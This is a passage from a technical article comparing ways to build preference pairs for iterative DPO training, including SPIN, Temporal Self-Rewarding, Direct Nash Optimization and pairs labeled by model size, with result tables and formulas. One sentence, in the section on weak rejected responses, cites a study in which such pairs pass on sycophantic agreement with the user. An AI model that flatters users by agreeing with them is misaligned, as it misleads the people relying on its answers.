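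To separate the effect of variety from the effect of being on-policy, they trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr, better than the UltraFeedback responses, and less varied within each pair. In the first round, Llama's responses added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own (5.6) and far less than the UltraFeedback pairs (12.7). After a first round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points, Llama's added 8.6, and another round on UltraFeedback added only 3.0.

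The first-round result supports the claim about variety, since training on better but more uniform responses worked less well. In the second round, Zephyr learned more from its own responses than from Llama's, even though Llama had a higher win rate at that point (24.6% versus 20.8%). This is harder to explain by quality alone, and being on-policy seems to have helped as well.

To find the boundary between the stages, Sun and colleagues have the judge compare two responses from the policy with two from the outside dataset, making four comparisons per prompt. If the outside responses win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the policy is in the first stage and should train on outside pairs. Otherwise it should train on its own pairs. They estimate that running the test on 2,000 prompts takes the equivalent of 3.2% of one pass of DPO training.

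Llama's responses won 62% of the comparisons before training, and Phi-2's won 23%. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after one outside round, which is consistent with the change in which source worked best for it. Across these three policies and two others, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its responses won 58% of the comparisons, but outside pairs added 8.5 points and on-policy pairs added 5.5.

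### What this means for late rounds

The stage results weaken the case for using outside responses to remedy late-round convergence. The outside dataset stays the same while the policy improves, so the policy's responses should win more of the comparisons each round. Following the test would then mean choosing on-policy pairs in the rounds where they are hardest to label. This trend already appears with Llama, where after the first outside round, a second added only 0.1 points, compared with 12.8 for an on-policy round.

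But the boundary test measures which source writes better responses, not whether the judge can tell the policy's responses apart. A policy in its fifth round might write eight excellent, nearly identical answers and pass the test easily, but pairs of those answers would still be near ties. A developer would need a second check, such as how often the judge reverses its verdict when the two responses swap places.

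None of these experiments reaches that point. Li and Khashabi, He and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues all ran a single round, and Sun and colleagues stopped after two. In the two-round experiment, Llama still seemed far from running out of contrast, since its second on-policy round added more than its first. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that iterative DPO with fresh on-policy pairs consistently beat DPO on a fixed dataset, though it required more sampling and labeling.

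Mixing should hold up better in late rounds if the developer also replaces the outside models with stronger ones. A developer whose policy is already the strongest model available can't do this, although a model of similar strength may still write different answers. Stronger outside models are also not enough by themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports that replacing the response generators in the team's older preference data with better ones brought no improvement at first. The new pairs beat the old ones only after the team took steps to preserve the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

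## The case for making the rejected response worse on purpose

Another model's response may be better or worse than the policy's, so a judge still has to decide which to label chosen. A developer can avoid most of that work by taking the rejected response from a source known to be weaker. In the radiator example, pairing the policy's best answer with the old checkpoint's gave the widest score gap of any scheme, and a developer could have labeled the two answers correctly knowing only where they came from.

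The bell-curve model shows how reliable such labels are. Suppose that the policy's responses are better than the weaker source's by *m* on average, and that quality has a spread of $q_1$ in the policy's responses and $q_2$ in the other source's. If the developer always labels the policy's response chosen, then

$$\text{label accuracy}=\Phi\!\Big(\frac{m}{\sqrt{q_1^2+q_2^2}}\Big)$$

The formula does not include the judge's error. With equal spreads, the label is right 64% of the time if the average lead *m* is half a standard deviation, 76% if it is one, and 92% if it is two. In a late round, when a judge labels only 60% of random on-policy pairs correctly, a lead of half a standard deviation is enough to produce more accurate labels. The lead should also grow as the policy improves, because the weaker source stays the same.

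The drawback is that every consistent difference between the two sources now matches the label. If the old checkpoint never uses headings and the policy always does, the policy can reduce the loss by learning to use headings. This may be why He and colleagues got worse results when the chosen response was always on-policy than when it could come from either source.

### Where the weaker response comes from

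An earlier checkpoint needs no extra training, since the developer already has it, and it writes much like the policy. A smaller model from the same family takes less compute to run and can be much weaker. The experiments below test both.

A third option is to ask for a worse answer. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives one model two versions of each prompt, one that encourages a good quality such as harmlessness and one that encourages the opposite. It labels the response to the first version as preferred, without a judge. It then trains a reward model on these pairs and uses that model to guide reinforcement learning. Both responses can come from the current policy, so the developer doesn't need a second model. The contrast also depends on the instructions instead of on chance differences between samples. But an answer written under instructions to be bad may contain mistakes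 that the policy would never make otherwise, which is why Pace and colleagues criticized such pairs as off-policy.

The developer can also edit one response to make the other. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLAIR, a method in which a stronger model makes small improvements to the policy's answer. The revised answer becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. An editor could instead create the rejected response by adding a flaw, for example by deleting the step of turning the heating off from the best radiator answer. The two responses would then differ almost only in that step, so the policy would have little else to learn from the pair.

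A small experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how strongly DPO can react to a single difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. After training to prefer answers with three such sections over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, making almost every word a heading. Training on the reverse preference instead brought the number down to 1.1, and training on pairs where both answers had three sections left it at 6.1. The policy learned the direction of the difference and went far past the chosen examples. A developer who adds only one kind of flaw to the rejected responses should therefore expect the policy to overcorrect for it. For example, if the only flaw is missing safety steps, the policy might start adding safety steps to everything.

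### Temporal Self-Rewarding

Wang and colleagues designed their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, to counter the ninefold shrinkage in the score gap that they had measured under ordinary self-rewarding. The rejected responses come from the past, and the chosen ones, where possible, from a slightly more advanced version of the policy. One round uses about 5,000 prompts and goes as follows:

1. The current policy and the initial model, which has had only supervised fine-tuning, each write seven responses to every prompt.
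2. The current policy, acting as a prompted judge, scores all 14.
3. The current policy's highest-scored response becomes chosen. The lowest-scored of the 14 becomes rejected, whichever model wrote it.
4. DPO on these pairs turns the current policy into a temporary next model.
5. The temporary model writes seven more responses to each prompt, and the current policy scores them. If the best of these beats the existing chosen response, it takes its place. The rejected response stays the same.
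6. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current policy, produces the policy for the next round. The temporary model is no longer needed.

The bell-curve model suggests how much the third step can widen the gap. Suppose that in a late round the current policy's spread of quality is a third of the judge's error, while the initial model's spread equals the judge's error and its responses are worse on average by the same amount. In units of the judge's error, the expected quality gap between the responses the judge rates best and worst of seven from the current policy is 0.29. Replacing the rejected response with the one the judge rates worst of seven from the initial model raises the gap to 2.1. Of the 1.8 increase, 1.0 comes from the initial model's lower average and 0.8 from its greater variety, which makes it easier for the judge to find a truly poor answer.

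The full method trains twice per round, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, graded by GPT-4o and not corrected for length, reached 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for self-rewarding. They also ran four rounds without the temporary model, using old rejected responses alone, and got 29.06%. The length-controlled win rates show how the three methods developed:

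| Round | Self-rewarding | Old rejected responses alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 14.4% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 21.0% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 24.8% | not run |
| 4 | 19.9% | 25.7% | not run |

The first round tests this explanation. The current policy is still the initial model, so the "old" responses are just seven more samples from the same model, and the method in effect pairs the best of seven with the worst of 14. It should do little better than self-rewarding, and it leads by only 1.1 points. The lead grows to 4.0 points in the second round and 7.2 in the third, when the rejected responses really are old. This is the best evidence that the age of the rejected response matters, although each figure comes from a single training run.

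The temporary model's contribution is harder to judge because it doubles the number of training runs. After two rounds, it adds 7 points to the length-controlled win rate. But with four training runs each, the full method leads the version without the temporary model by 2.2 points, or 0.4 without the length correction. Old rejected responses therefore account for most of the improvement over self-rewarding.

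The size of the benefit varied widely between models. The table compares the final models, after four rounds of self-rewarding or two of the full method:

| Model | Length-controlled: self-rewarding | Length-controlled: full method | Uncorrected: self-rewarding | Uncorrected: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9% | 27.9% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
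| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.6% | 38.7% | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5% | 34.0% | 18.1% | 35.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 35.2% |

At 70B, the uncorrected win rate rose only 0.75 points, from 32.91% to 33.66%, which is too little to distinguish from chance on 805 prompts. The corrected win rate rose 3.1 points. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the largest model benefited less. A larger model may write fewer poor answers to begin with, so its old responses may offer less contrast.

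Some of the improvement comes from longer answers. Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 1,324 characters before training, 1,882 after self-rewarding and 2,063 after the full method. Correcting for length reduces the method's lead from 9.8 points to 8.0 for this model and removes it for Llama-3.2-3B.

Length may also explain the results when Wang and colleagues replaced the policy's own grading with AutoJ-13B, a language model trained to grade answers. The uncorrected win rate rose from 31.3% after the first round to 35.4% after the second, while the corrected rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. Four rounds of self-rewarding with the same judge ended at a corrected rate of 19.6%, leaving an advantage of only 0.3 points. Old rejected responses widen the quality gap, but the judge still picks the best and worst responses, so any bias it has toward long answers still affects the pairs.

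### Training on two weak models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that if a policy learns from the difference between two responses, the chosen response need not be good either. It proposes that some pairs can improve a model even though their chosen responses are no better than what the model already writes, so that imitating them would not help the model or would make it worse.

The main test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned model from which the *Tulu 3* team trained their released 8B model. The *Tulu 3* preference data contains responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o labeled them at a cost of about $10,000. The new recipe kept only the prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, and no judge evaluated the responses. Generating them took about 6% of the original computing power.

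| Training pairs | Average over 11 benchmarks | Chosen model's own average |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 57.2 | |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| *Tulu 3* preference data | 63.0 | |

The best cheap dataset matched the expensive one. Its average was 0.4 points higher, but that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, and without that benchmark both averages are 66.1. The policy improved by 2 points even when the chosen responses came from a model 11 points weaker than the policy. The recipe also raised a second policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

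To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4o judge the Qwen pairs, and it preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 from labeling by size, so changing nearly a fifth of the labels made almost no difference. If the disagreements were mostly on near ties, this fits the earlier finding that errors on such pairs do little harm, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were.

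The researchers then varied the size of the gap. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, always choosing the larger model's response. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Benchmark results improved as the average score gap grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Both the 3B-over-1.5B pairs and the *Tulu 3* data lie beyond that point, which helps explain why they performed equally well. Two datasets that paired the 72B model with a slightly smaller one made the policy worse, despite a positive gap.

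The 0.55 is an average over a dataset in which some pairs have large gaps and others have none or the wrong sign, so it can't be used as a minimum for individual pairs the way LLM-jp-4 uses its two-point rule. It suggests that a moderately weaker source is enough and that a developer gains little from making the rejected responses as bad as possible.

In most of these experiments, unlike in iterative training, neither response comes from the policy. In the test closest to a real round, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. Training the 8B model on these pairs raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and training it on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. These results are in the predicted direction, but a gain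 of 0.4 points is small.

### Why the difference can be right when both answers are wrong

The researchers also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and so is the truth. A model classifies a point by which side of its arrow the point falls on, so its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the true one. A student learns from two teachers by moving toward the labels of the better teacher and away from those of the worse one. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

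$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher's arrow and $\theta_r$ the worse one's. Both teachers may be less accurate than the student. But the better teacher points more nearly toward the truth, so subtracting one arrow from the other leaves a part that points toward the truth, plus a part made up of the teachers' errors.

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with the truth. Training initially improves the student if

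$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,n$$

where *n* measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles to one another, so *n* is close to zero and nearly any lead for the better teacher is enough. For example, a student that is 80% accurate can learn from teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve it. Training has to stop in time, because the teachers' errors eventually outweigh the useful part.

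The guarantee assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. That assumption fails when the policy writes its own chosen responses, as in Temporal Self-Rewarding, because the student is then also the better teacher. Putting $\theta_c=\theta_0$ into the condition reduces it to

$$\cos(\theta_0,\theta_r)\;>\;\frac{\alpha_r}{\alpha_0}$$

The weaker model must resemble the student closely enough for training to help. If the student is 80% accurate and the weaker model 60%, they must agree on more than about 62% of the labels. With unrelated errors they would agree on only 58%, and training would make the student worse, because an unrelated weak model is also right about some things the student gets wrong, and moving away from it discards those too. An earlier checkpoint shares many of the policy's mistakes and usually has more of them, so moving away from it is more likely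 to lead toward the truth. This gives a developer some reason to prefer an old checkpoint or a close sibling to an arbitrary bad model, though the proof is for a linear classifier and may not carry over to language models. The proof also predicts that the improvement keeps growing with the difference between the teachers, but in the Qwen experiments it leveled off.

### Where the recipe failed

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* could not reproduce the finding that pairs labeled by model size match judge-labeled data. The researchers took a preference dataset with responses from many models and labels from a prompted judge. They made a second version by replacing all the responses with ones from a larger and a smaller model, then trained the same policies on both versions. Across six policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the judge-labeled data raised average benchmark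 scores by 2.2 points. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, with the larger model's response preferred, lowered them by 0.4 points and did worse than the judge-labeled data for every policy.

The dataset's designers built it for a seventh policy, OLMo2-1B-SFT, which improved by 4.80 points when trained on the judged data. Training it on data from five different pairs of models instead changed its score by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, with an average of −0.14. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to consistent differences in style between the two models in each pair, which let the policy distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones without learning which answer is better.

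Mixing more models helped somewhat. Sorting nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always choosing the response from the higher tier raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B, but did not raise it for Mistral-7B. The judged data still did better for all four policies in this test.

It's unclear why the two studies disagree, but their benchmarks may be part of the reason. AlpacaEval 2 accounted for about a third of Tülu's average gain, and the later study has no test of open-ended chat. But Tülu also gained 4.4 points on the other ten benchmarks, far more than any policy in the later study gained from a single pair of models. The later study also didn't use the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best, and most of its policies were smaller. Labeling by size can work very well, but a developer can't count on it with a new pair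 of models.

A model that is weaker overall may be better in some respects, and using its responses as the rejected ones then teaches the policy to be worse in those respects. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to talk into unsafe answers than the 1.5B model, with an average safety score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that training on pairs that prefer the 3B model's responses to the 1.5B model's lowered Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score on the same tests from 90.1 to 74.7, and suggests that the policy learned this weakness from the pairs. That can be only part of the cause, because the score also fell to 79.1 with the *Tulu 3* data and to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, even though the larger Llama is more resistant than the smaller one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that pairs from a larger and a smaller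 model can also pass on a tendency to agree with the user, even when the prompts have nothing to do with that tendency.

### Olmo 3 and other open models

*Olmo 3* adopted the recipe for its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Too few open models do this to supply the varied pool of responses that a judge needs, so Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. *Olmo 3* filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those that named another model as the writer. It did not filter the rejected ones, on the theory that their faults might be useful.

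An ablation on a development version of the 7B model separated the effect of the pairs from that of the chosen responses. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks:

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (writes the chosen responses) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (writes the rejected responses) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 |
| The same, then imitation of the chosen responses | 64.5 |
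| The same, then DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score by 5.8 points, while DPO on pairs containing those responses raised it by 2.6. The team suspects that the chosen responses were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2.

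The benefit also lasted into the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This stage reached an average of 74.1 when it started from the model trained with DPO, compared with 71.9 when it started from the fine-tuned 7B model. But this ablation did not compare the 0.6B model with other sources of rejected responses, so it supports using a contrast but doesn't show that the widest one was best. The team also found that DPO had to be stopped early to work well.

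For its models that answer without a long chain of thought, *Olmo 3* had more responses to choose from and used both pairs labeled by model size and pairs labeled by a judge. Combining them gave better results than either kind alone. *Olmo 3* cites SmolLM3, a small open model from 2025, as another model trained on pairs of responses from models of different reasoning ability.

According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on the reused 7B reasoning pairs at first made Instella-MoE less accurate. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and its training included mechanisms that spread the work evenly among them. Once the developers switched these mechanisms off during DPO, the same pairs made the model's responses more helpful without harming its reasoning. The recipe had not caused this problem in a model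 without experts, so the pairs were probably not the cause.

### Can a policy learn from mistakes it no longer makes?

The main objection to deliberately weak rejected responses is that training on them may barely improve the policy. For example, by the fourth round the policy may always mention turning the heating off, so a rejected answer that omits this adds little. The policy's remaining faults are subtler, and an old checkpoint's worst answers don't isolate them.

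A simplified policy makes the objection precise. Suppose that the policy keeps a separate score for each kind of answer and turns the scores into probabilities. A small DPO step of size *s* then changes the probability of any kind of answer *y* that is not in the pair by the proportion

$$\frac{\Delta\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}\approx -s\,\big(\pi(y_w)-\pi(y_l)\big)$$

If the policy almost never gives the rejected kind of answer, $\pi(y_l)$ is close to zero and the rejected response has almost no effect on the training step. The step then mainly makes the chosen answer more likely.

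If real policies worked this way, DPO with a very weak rejected response should have much the same effect as imitating the chosen one, but in experiments the two had opposite effects. Imitation lowered Olmo 3's average and DPO raised it, even though a 7B reasoning model would seldom write anything as poor as the 0.6B model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also got worse when it imitated its own responses and improved when DPO paired them with weaker ones. Because a real network's answers share parameters, training against a crude mistake can also reduce milder versions of it. For example, training against a chain of thought that skips three steps can make the model less likely to skip a single step.

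The reference model also affects how much the policy learns from old mistakes. Wang and colleagues reset it to the current policy every round, so each pair starts with a weight of one half, however bad the rejected response. If the reference model stayed fixed at the initial model, DPO would give many new pairs little weight, because the policy would already have moved away from the old mistakes in earlier rounds.

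Even with resets, the benefit may run out. With old rejected responses alone, Llama-3.1-8B's length-controlled win rate rose by 6.6 points in the second round, 3.8 in the third and only 1.0 in the fourth. Self-rewarding gained 2.4 points in its fourth round and began to catch up. This would be expected if the initial model's mistakes were becoming irrelevant, though one round of one model could be noise. A developer could take rejected responses from a checkpoint two or three rounds old, which would make fewer of the mistakes the policy no longer makes. Wang and colleagues used the initial model throughout, so their results don't show whether a more recent checkpoint would sustain the improvement.

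## The case for using a reference answer as the chosen response

A developer can pair the policy's own samples with a reference answer, such as the heating engineer's answer about the radiator. This keeps the chosen response better than what the policy usually writes, whereas using an old checkpoint keeps the rejected response weak. If the developer trusts the reference enough to always choose it, they don't need a judge, so a judge's bias toward long answers can't affect the label. The rejected response is still on-policy, so training acts on mistakes the policy makes.

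The accuracy formula for weaker sources also applies here, but *m* is now the reference's average lead over the policy. If reference and policy responses vary equally in quality, always choosing the reference is more accurate than an AI judge that labels 60% of late on-policy pairs correctly, until the lead falls below about 0.36 standard deviations. Unlike the lead over an old checkpoint, the reference's lead shrinks as the policy improves. Once the policy is one standard deviation ahead, 76% of the labels are wrong.

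### SPIN

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simplest version, called SPIN. In each round, the previous round's policy responds to prompts from a dataset that pairs each prompt with an example answer. The new policy then trains, with a loss much like DPO's, to prefer each example answer to the old policy's response.

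The starting model had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the UltraChat dataset, which also supplied the 50,000 reference answers. The model's average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Its score on MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades conversations out of ten, rose from 5.94 to 6.78.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the training objective reaches its optimum only when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the reference answers. This limits SPIN to the quality of the references. If a policy writes better answers than they do, further training pulls it back toward them.

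### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, let a judge decide whether the reference deserves to be chosen. The name comes from game theory: in its theoretical form, the method approaches a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The practical form is iterative DPO with the following steps:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference answer.
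2. GPT-4 Turbo, now acting as a prompted judge, scores all six side by side on a six-point scale.
3. Any response that scores 5 or 6 can be chosen. It forms a pair with every response that scored at least two points lower, or one point lower if the policy wrote the chosen response.
4. The policy trains on these pairs and a sample of pairs from earlier rounds, with the reference model reset to the current policy.

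In the first round, the judge scored the reference above a policy response in 30,700 new pairs and below it in 4,200. By the third round, the reference scored higher in 7,100 new pairs and lower in 32,400. SPIN's rule would have made the reference the chosen response in all 32,400.

### When the policy overtakes the reference

The radiator example shows how the rules diverge. In the first round, the engineer's answer scores 8.6 and the policy's eight samples score between 6.2 and 8.1. Suppose that after several rounds every sample scores 1.2 points higher. The best then scores 9.3, the worst scores 7.4, and six of the eight score higher than the engineer's answer.

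| Rule | First round: chosen, rejected | Score gap | Later round: chosen, rejected | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference over a random sample (SPIN) | 8.6, 7.55 on average | 1.05 | 8.6, 8.75 on average | −0.15 |
| Reference over the worst sample | 8.6, 6.2 | 2.4 | 8.6, 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Judge picks the best and worst of all nine | 8.6, 6.2 | 2.4 | 9.3, 7.4 | 1.9 |

SPIN now trains the policy to prefer the engineer's answer to a higher-scored response in six cases out of eight. Rejecting only the worst sample keeps the label correct for longer, but the policy still trains toward the engineer's answer, which scored 8.6, when it can already write one that scores 9.3. If the judge picks the chosen response, it picks the one that scored 9.3, and training can continue past the reference's score.

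However, the reference no longer widens the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The gap of 1.9 is the same as when the best and worst of eight samples are paired without a reference, and in a real later round the samples would also have grown more alike. Direct Nash Optimization pairs any two responses whose scores differ enough, so it can still use a reference that the samples outscore as a rejected response. The reference was the rejected response in most of the third round's pairs.

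Rosset and colleagues compared the rules on Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4o to write the reference answers and to judge responses in both training and the benchmark. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates after three rounds. The baseline is GPT-4 Turbo for Orca and GPT-4o for Llama, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

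| Rule | Orca: length-controlled | Orca: uncorrected | Llama: length-controlled | Llama: uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 7.0% | 31.7% | 35.5% |
| No reference answers | not run | not run | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Reference always chosen | 16.2% | 16.1% | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs in which the judge prefers the reference | 21.6% | 19.2% | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| Judge decides | 22.6% | 25.0% | 43.9% | 41.8% |

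With the length correction, letting the judge pick the chosen response works best for both models, and always choosing the reference is the worst way to use references. For Llama, always choosing the reference did slightly worse than using no references. Keeping only the pairs that the judge confirms leaves fewer new pairs in later rounds. For Orca, the number fell from 42,400 in the first round to 9,900 in the third.

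The evidence from Llama is weaker than the 8.7-point lead suggests. The lead disappears without the length correction. The policy trained under the full rule wrote the longest answers, averaging 5,324 characters compared with 3,207 when the reference was always chosen. Tsai and colleagues note that they haven't validated the correction for such long answers. They also trained each version only once.

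It is also unclear whether Orca overtook its references. In the third round, GPT-4 Turbo gave the policy's samples an average score of 5.25 and its own reference answers 4.59. Yet the finished policy won only 25% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge is also based on GPT-4 Turbo. The prompts and the grading method differ, but the contrast suggests that in many of the 32,400 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo preferred a policy response that was no better than the reference. Length may be one reason, since the policy's average response had grown from 162 words to 671 after one round and then fallen to 361.

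A judge that can recognize a better answer can also overrule a good reference by mistake. When experts have checked the reference, a developer may prefer to trust it, or show it to the judge as a guide for grading the policy's samples.

### How close this is to supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues prove that the rejected responses contribute very little when the chosen responses come from a fixed source and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy at every step.

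Their proof starts from the DPO gradient, in which every pair has a weight near one half while the implicit rewards are small. As in the argument for random pairs, the direction *g*(*y*) that makes a response more likely averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so the downward pushes on the rejected responses cancel. What remains is an upward push on the chosen responses, which is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The weights aren't exactly one half, however, and correcting for this adds a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

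$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]}_{\text{supervised fine-tuning loss}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{drift}}\Big)$$

The approximation holds for small β. When β is 0.1, a pair's weight stays between 0.38 and 0.62 if its two log-probability ratios differ by less than 5.

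This result undermines part of the case for references. A strong reference keeps the quality gap between the two responses wide while the policy is worse than the reference, but that gap doesn't drive learning, because the policy would move in nearly the same direction by imitating the reference. The result doesn't apply when the rejected responses come from an old checkpoint or a smaller model, because *g* doesn't average to zero over another model's responses.

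Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they took the answer that a trained reward model scored highest among those available. They used these answers either as chosen responses in DPO with fresh rejected samples or as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs:

| Source of prompts | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO with fresh rejected samples |
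|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| Open Assistant 2 | 12.7% | 18.7% | 19.0% |

DPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 1.8 points on UltraFeedback and 0.3 on Open Assistant 2. It also led by less than a point in seven of eight comparisons on other benchmarks. The rejected samples may therefore help a little, but most of the improvement came from the chosen answers. Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't require generating new samples throughout training.

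Two earlier experiments found larger differences. Chen and colleagues report that continued supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat brought no lasting gain, while SPIN kept improving the same model. Rosset and colleagues fine-tuned Orca on GPT-4 Turbo's answers and reached a length-controlled win rate of 11.6%, compared with 16.2% when SPIN used GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the chosen responses.

These results don't contradict the theorem, because SPIN collects rejected samples only once per round. As the policy changes during the round, the old samples become less typical of it, and the updates that lower their probability no longer cancel out. Those updates then move the policy away from its earlier version, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. Rosset and colleagues also fine-tuned at a tenth of the learning rate they used for most other runs, which could account for some of the difference.

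### Why SPIN lost to self-rewarding

Wang and colleagues included SPIN among the baselines for Temporal Self-Rewarding and also ran a variant, SPIN-Fair, which uses the policy's lowest-scored sample as the rejected response. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, had a length-controlled win rate of 8.73%.

| Round | SPIN | SPIN-Fair | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.63% | 7.37% | 13.29% |
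| 2 | 7.09% | 7.82% | 17.00% |
| 3 | 4.97% | 5.83% | 17.54% |
| 4 | 8.93% | 9.82% | 19.92% |

Both versions of SPIN were worse than the starting model for three rounds and barely better after the fourth. Self-rewarding, which used no reference answers in these rounds, more than doubled the win rate.

The quality of the references probably explains much of this. They were high-ranked answers from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback, mostly written by volunteers and 2023 models. Wang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the starting model on 5,000 answers from the same pool. The model had therefore already learned to imitate such answers, and SPIN could add little.

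SPIN did better with stronger references, gaining 5.4 points for Orca with answers from GPT-4 Turbo and 3.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with answers from GPT-4o. In the test by Pan and colleagues, the UltraFeedback references had a higher average reward score than those from Open Assistant 2 (−0.93 vs. −3.00), and training on them gained 24.9 points instead of 6.3. But the UltraFeedback set also had nine times as many prompts, so reference quality was not the only difference.

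SPIN also lost to the judge-decides rule when both used the same strong references, so poor references can't be the whole explanation. Fixing the chosen and rejected roles in advance may itself be harmful, as it seemed to be in He and colleagues' experiment with outside responses.

SPIN can also overshoot its target. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that DPO would reach if training ran to completion on chosen and rejected responses drawn independently from two sources. In SPIN, the rejected responses come from the reference model $\pi_t$, so if $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the reference answers, the formula becomes

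$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a β of 1, the new policy matches the references exactly, and with a smaller β it overshoots them. If the lengths of the policy's answers and of the references follow bell curves with the same spread, then at the β of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, the policy's average length would move ten times as far as needed to reach the references' average. The next round would move it back in the opposite direction.

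Real training stops long before that, but the results look like a milder version of the same swing. Answers averaged 1,324 characters before SPIN, then 1,712, 1,150, 1,705 and 1,404 after the four rounds. The length of SPIN-Fair's answers alternated in the same way. Differences between the batches of prompts could also be the cause, since both versions used the same batch in each round.

### References in later rounds

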